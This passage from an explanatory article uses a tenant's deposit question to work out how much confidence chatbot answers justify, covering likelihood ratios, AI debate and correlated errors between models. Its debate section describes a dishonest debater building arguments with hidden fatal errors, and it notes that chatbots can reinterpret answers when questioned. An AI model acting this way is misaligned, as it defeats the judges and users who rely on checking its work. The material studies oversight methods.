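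Passing each test has a likelihood ratio of at least 2, less than the 4.75 for looking up a source. Because every test is fresh, the ratios multiply, so four passes are enough to raise confidence from 70% to 95%, and 20 would raise it from 1% to 99.99%.

The method works because the program commits to C before it sees *r*, it can't predict *r*, and the questioner does the comparison without its help. A chat meets the first condition only if the user holds the chatbot to its original wording. Otherwise, the chatbot can reinterpret its answer when a question exposes a problem. Users could meet the second by asking unpredictable questions, but "Are you sure?" and "What is your source?" are easy to anticipate. Even an unpredictable question helps little if the user can't judge the reply without the chatbot. There is also no guarantee that a wrong answer about tenancy law will fail half of the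 tenant's questions.

Some answers in a chat meet these conditions. If a chatbot solves an equation or writes a spreadsheet formula, the user can test the answer on randomly chosen numbers and do the arithmetic outside the chat. But a formula may be wrong for only a few inputs, so passing 20 tests doesn't always justify the same confidence.

### Errors that are hard to find

In a long chain of reasoning, a single false step can make the conclusion wrong. If one step in 40 is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 50% chance of checking the false one. But if an opponent can point to the false step, the judge only needs to check that one.

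Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge of a debate would have to read. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or names a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If Bob names a step, the judge checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. Naming one step among a million takes 20 binary digits (bits), so the judge reads about 23 bits in all, including the result and inputs.

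Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. For an input of a million bits, the estimate is around 20 queries. Each query reads only one bit, so the result doesn't mean that 20 questions to a chatbot are enough.

The proof also assumes two opposed debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error if there is one. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a serious obstacle to this in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution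 to it.

A judge who rejects every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw will also reject sound arguments that are just as long and hard to check. But if nobody can find the flaw in a bad argument, the judge is almost as likely to find no flaw in a bad argument as in a good one. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is little evidence that the argument is sound. Likewise, a tenant who questions each step of a chatbot's explanation and gets a plausible reply every time has little evidence that the explanation is correct if the tenant couldn't have found a flaw in it.

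*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different kind of debate, in which one AI breaks the answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The proposal is theoretical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two relevant open questions: what happens when debaters have limited computing power, and whether real language models can achieve the short checks the theory predicts.

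### What a second model adds

An ordinary user doesn't have two trained debaters, but can easily ask another company's chatbot the same question. If the second chatbot agrees, that is strong evidence for the answer if the two models make different mistakes, and weak evidence if they make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

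Suppose two models each get 70% of 1,000 questions right. In the second column of the table, their mistakes are unrelated and each wrong answer is a random choice among three. In the third, hard questions tend to defeat both models, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' first set. (The number of questions on which both are wrong is invented.)

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
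|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 580 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 180 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 30 | 108 |
| Justified confidence when they agree | 94% | 84% |

The second model's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 7 if the two models' errors are unrelated, but only 2.3 if they share errors, which is less than half the ratio for the tenant's source check.

How much agreement between models justifies confidence also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to four models from different developers. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on competition mathematics problems but only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test. The published rates imply that the science figure comes from about 26 questions, six of which all four models got wrong in the same way, for example by assuming the same textbook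 unit. The panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of the science questions overall. This is unusually low for such models, so the way Liu ran or marked the test may have affected the results.

Asking the same model again usually justifies less added confidence than asking a different model. Liu found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model and 0.47 between models from different families, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results in which GPT-4.1 had answered each GPQA question 50 times. When at least 80% of its attempts agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model both got only 12 to 15 questions wrong, and on those questions they chose the same wrong option 50% to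 71% of the time.

Choosing a very different model reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. After they adjusted for the agreement expected by chance, the pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance would produce.

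Shared errors are a particular problem in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The three models together count as about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for effective sample size.

Another model can also review an answer instead of producing its own. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. The different model may simply have been a better reviewer, and Song could not confirm that all the records were unedited. Because the two models together still missed 43% of the errors, a clean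 report from both would be only 2.3 times as likely for correct work as for work containing one such error, assuming correct work always passed.

### One answer from start to finish

The chatbot has said that a deposit must be returned within thirty days, and the tenant is 70% confident that this is right. An angry letter would be embarrassing if the limit were longer, so the tenant will send one only at 95% confidence and will drop the matter if confidence falls to 5%. The rates in the table are illustrative, and those in each row are adjusted for what the tenant has already learned.

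| Result | Probability if right | Probability if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies that it is sure | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 72% |
| Chatbot gives a clear explanation | 98% | 98% | 1 | 72% |
| A second model gives the same limit | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 86% |
| The clause in the statute matches | 95% | 35% | 2.7 | 94% |
| A tenants' adviser gives the same limit | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99% |

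The tenant asks the second model "How long can a landlord keep a deposit?" without mentioning thirty days, so that its reply is as independent as possible. Its agreement rules out many mistakes that only the first chatbot would make. If the answer is still wrong, both models are more likely to have learned it from the same outdated pages, and the tenant might find one of those pages instead of the current law. So the table gives a wrong answer a 35% chance of matching the clause, up from 20% in the earlier example. This lowers the likelihood ratio of the source check from 4.75 to 2.7, which leaves the tenant just short of 95% confidence.

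The tenant then calls an advice line, describes the lease and again leaves out the chatbot's answer. The adviser also says thirty days, which raises the tenant's confidence above 95%, so the tenant stops asking and sends the letter. If the adviser had given a different limit, the tenant's confidence would have fallen from 94% to 64%, and the tenant would have had to wait to send the letter. If the tenant had called the adviser first, that one answer would have raised their confidence from 70% to 95%.
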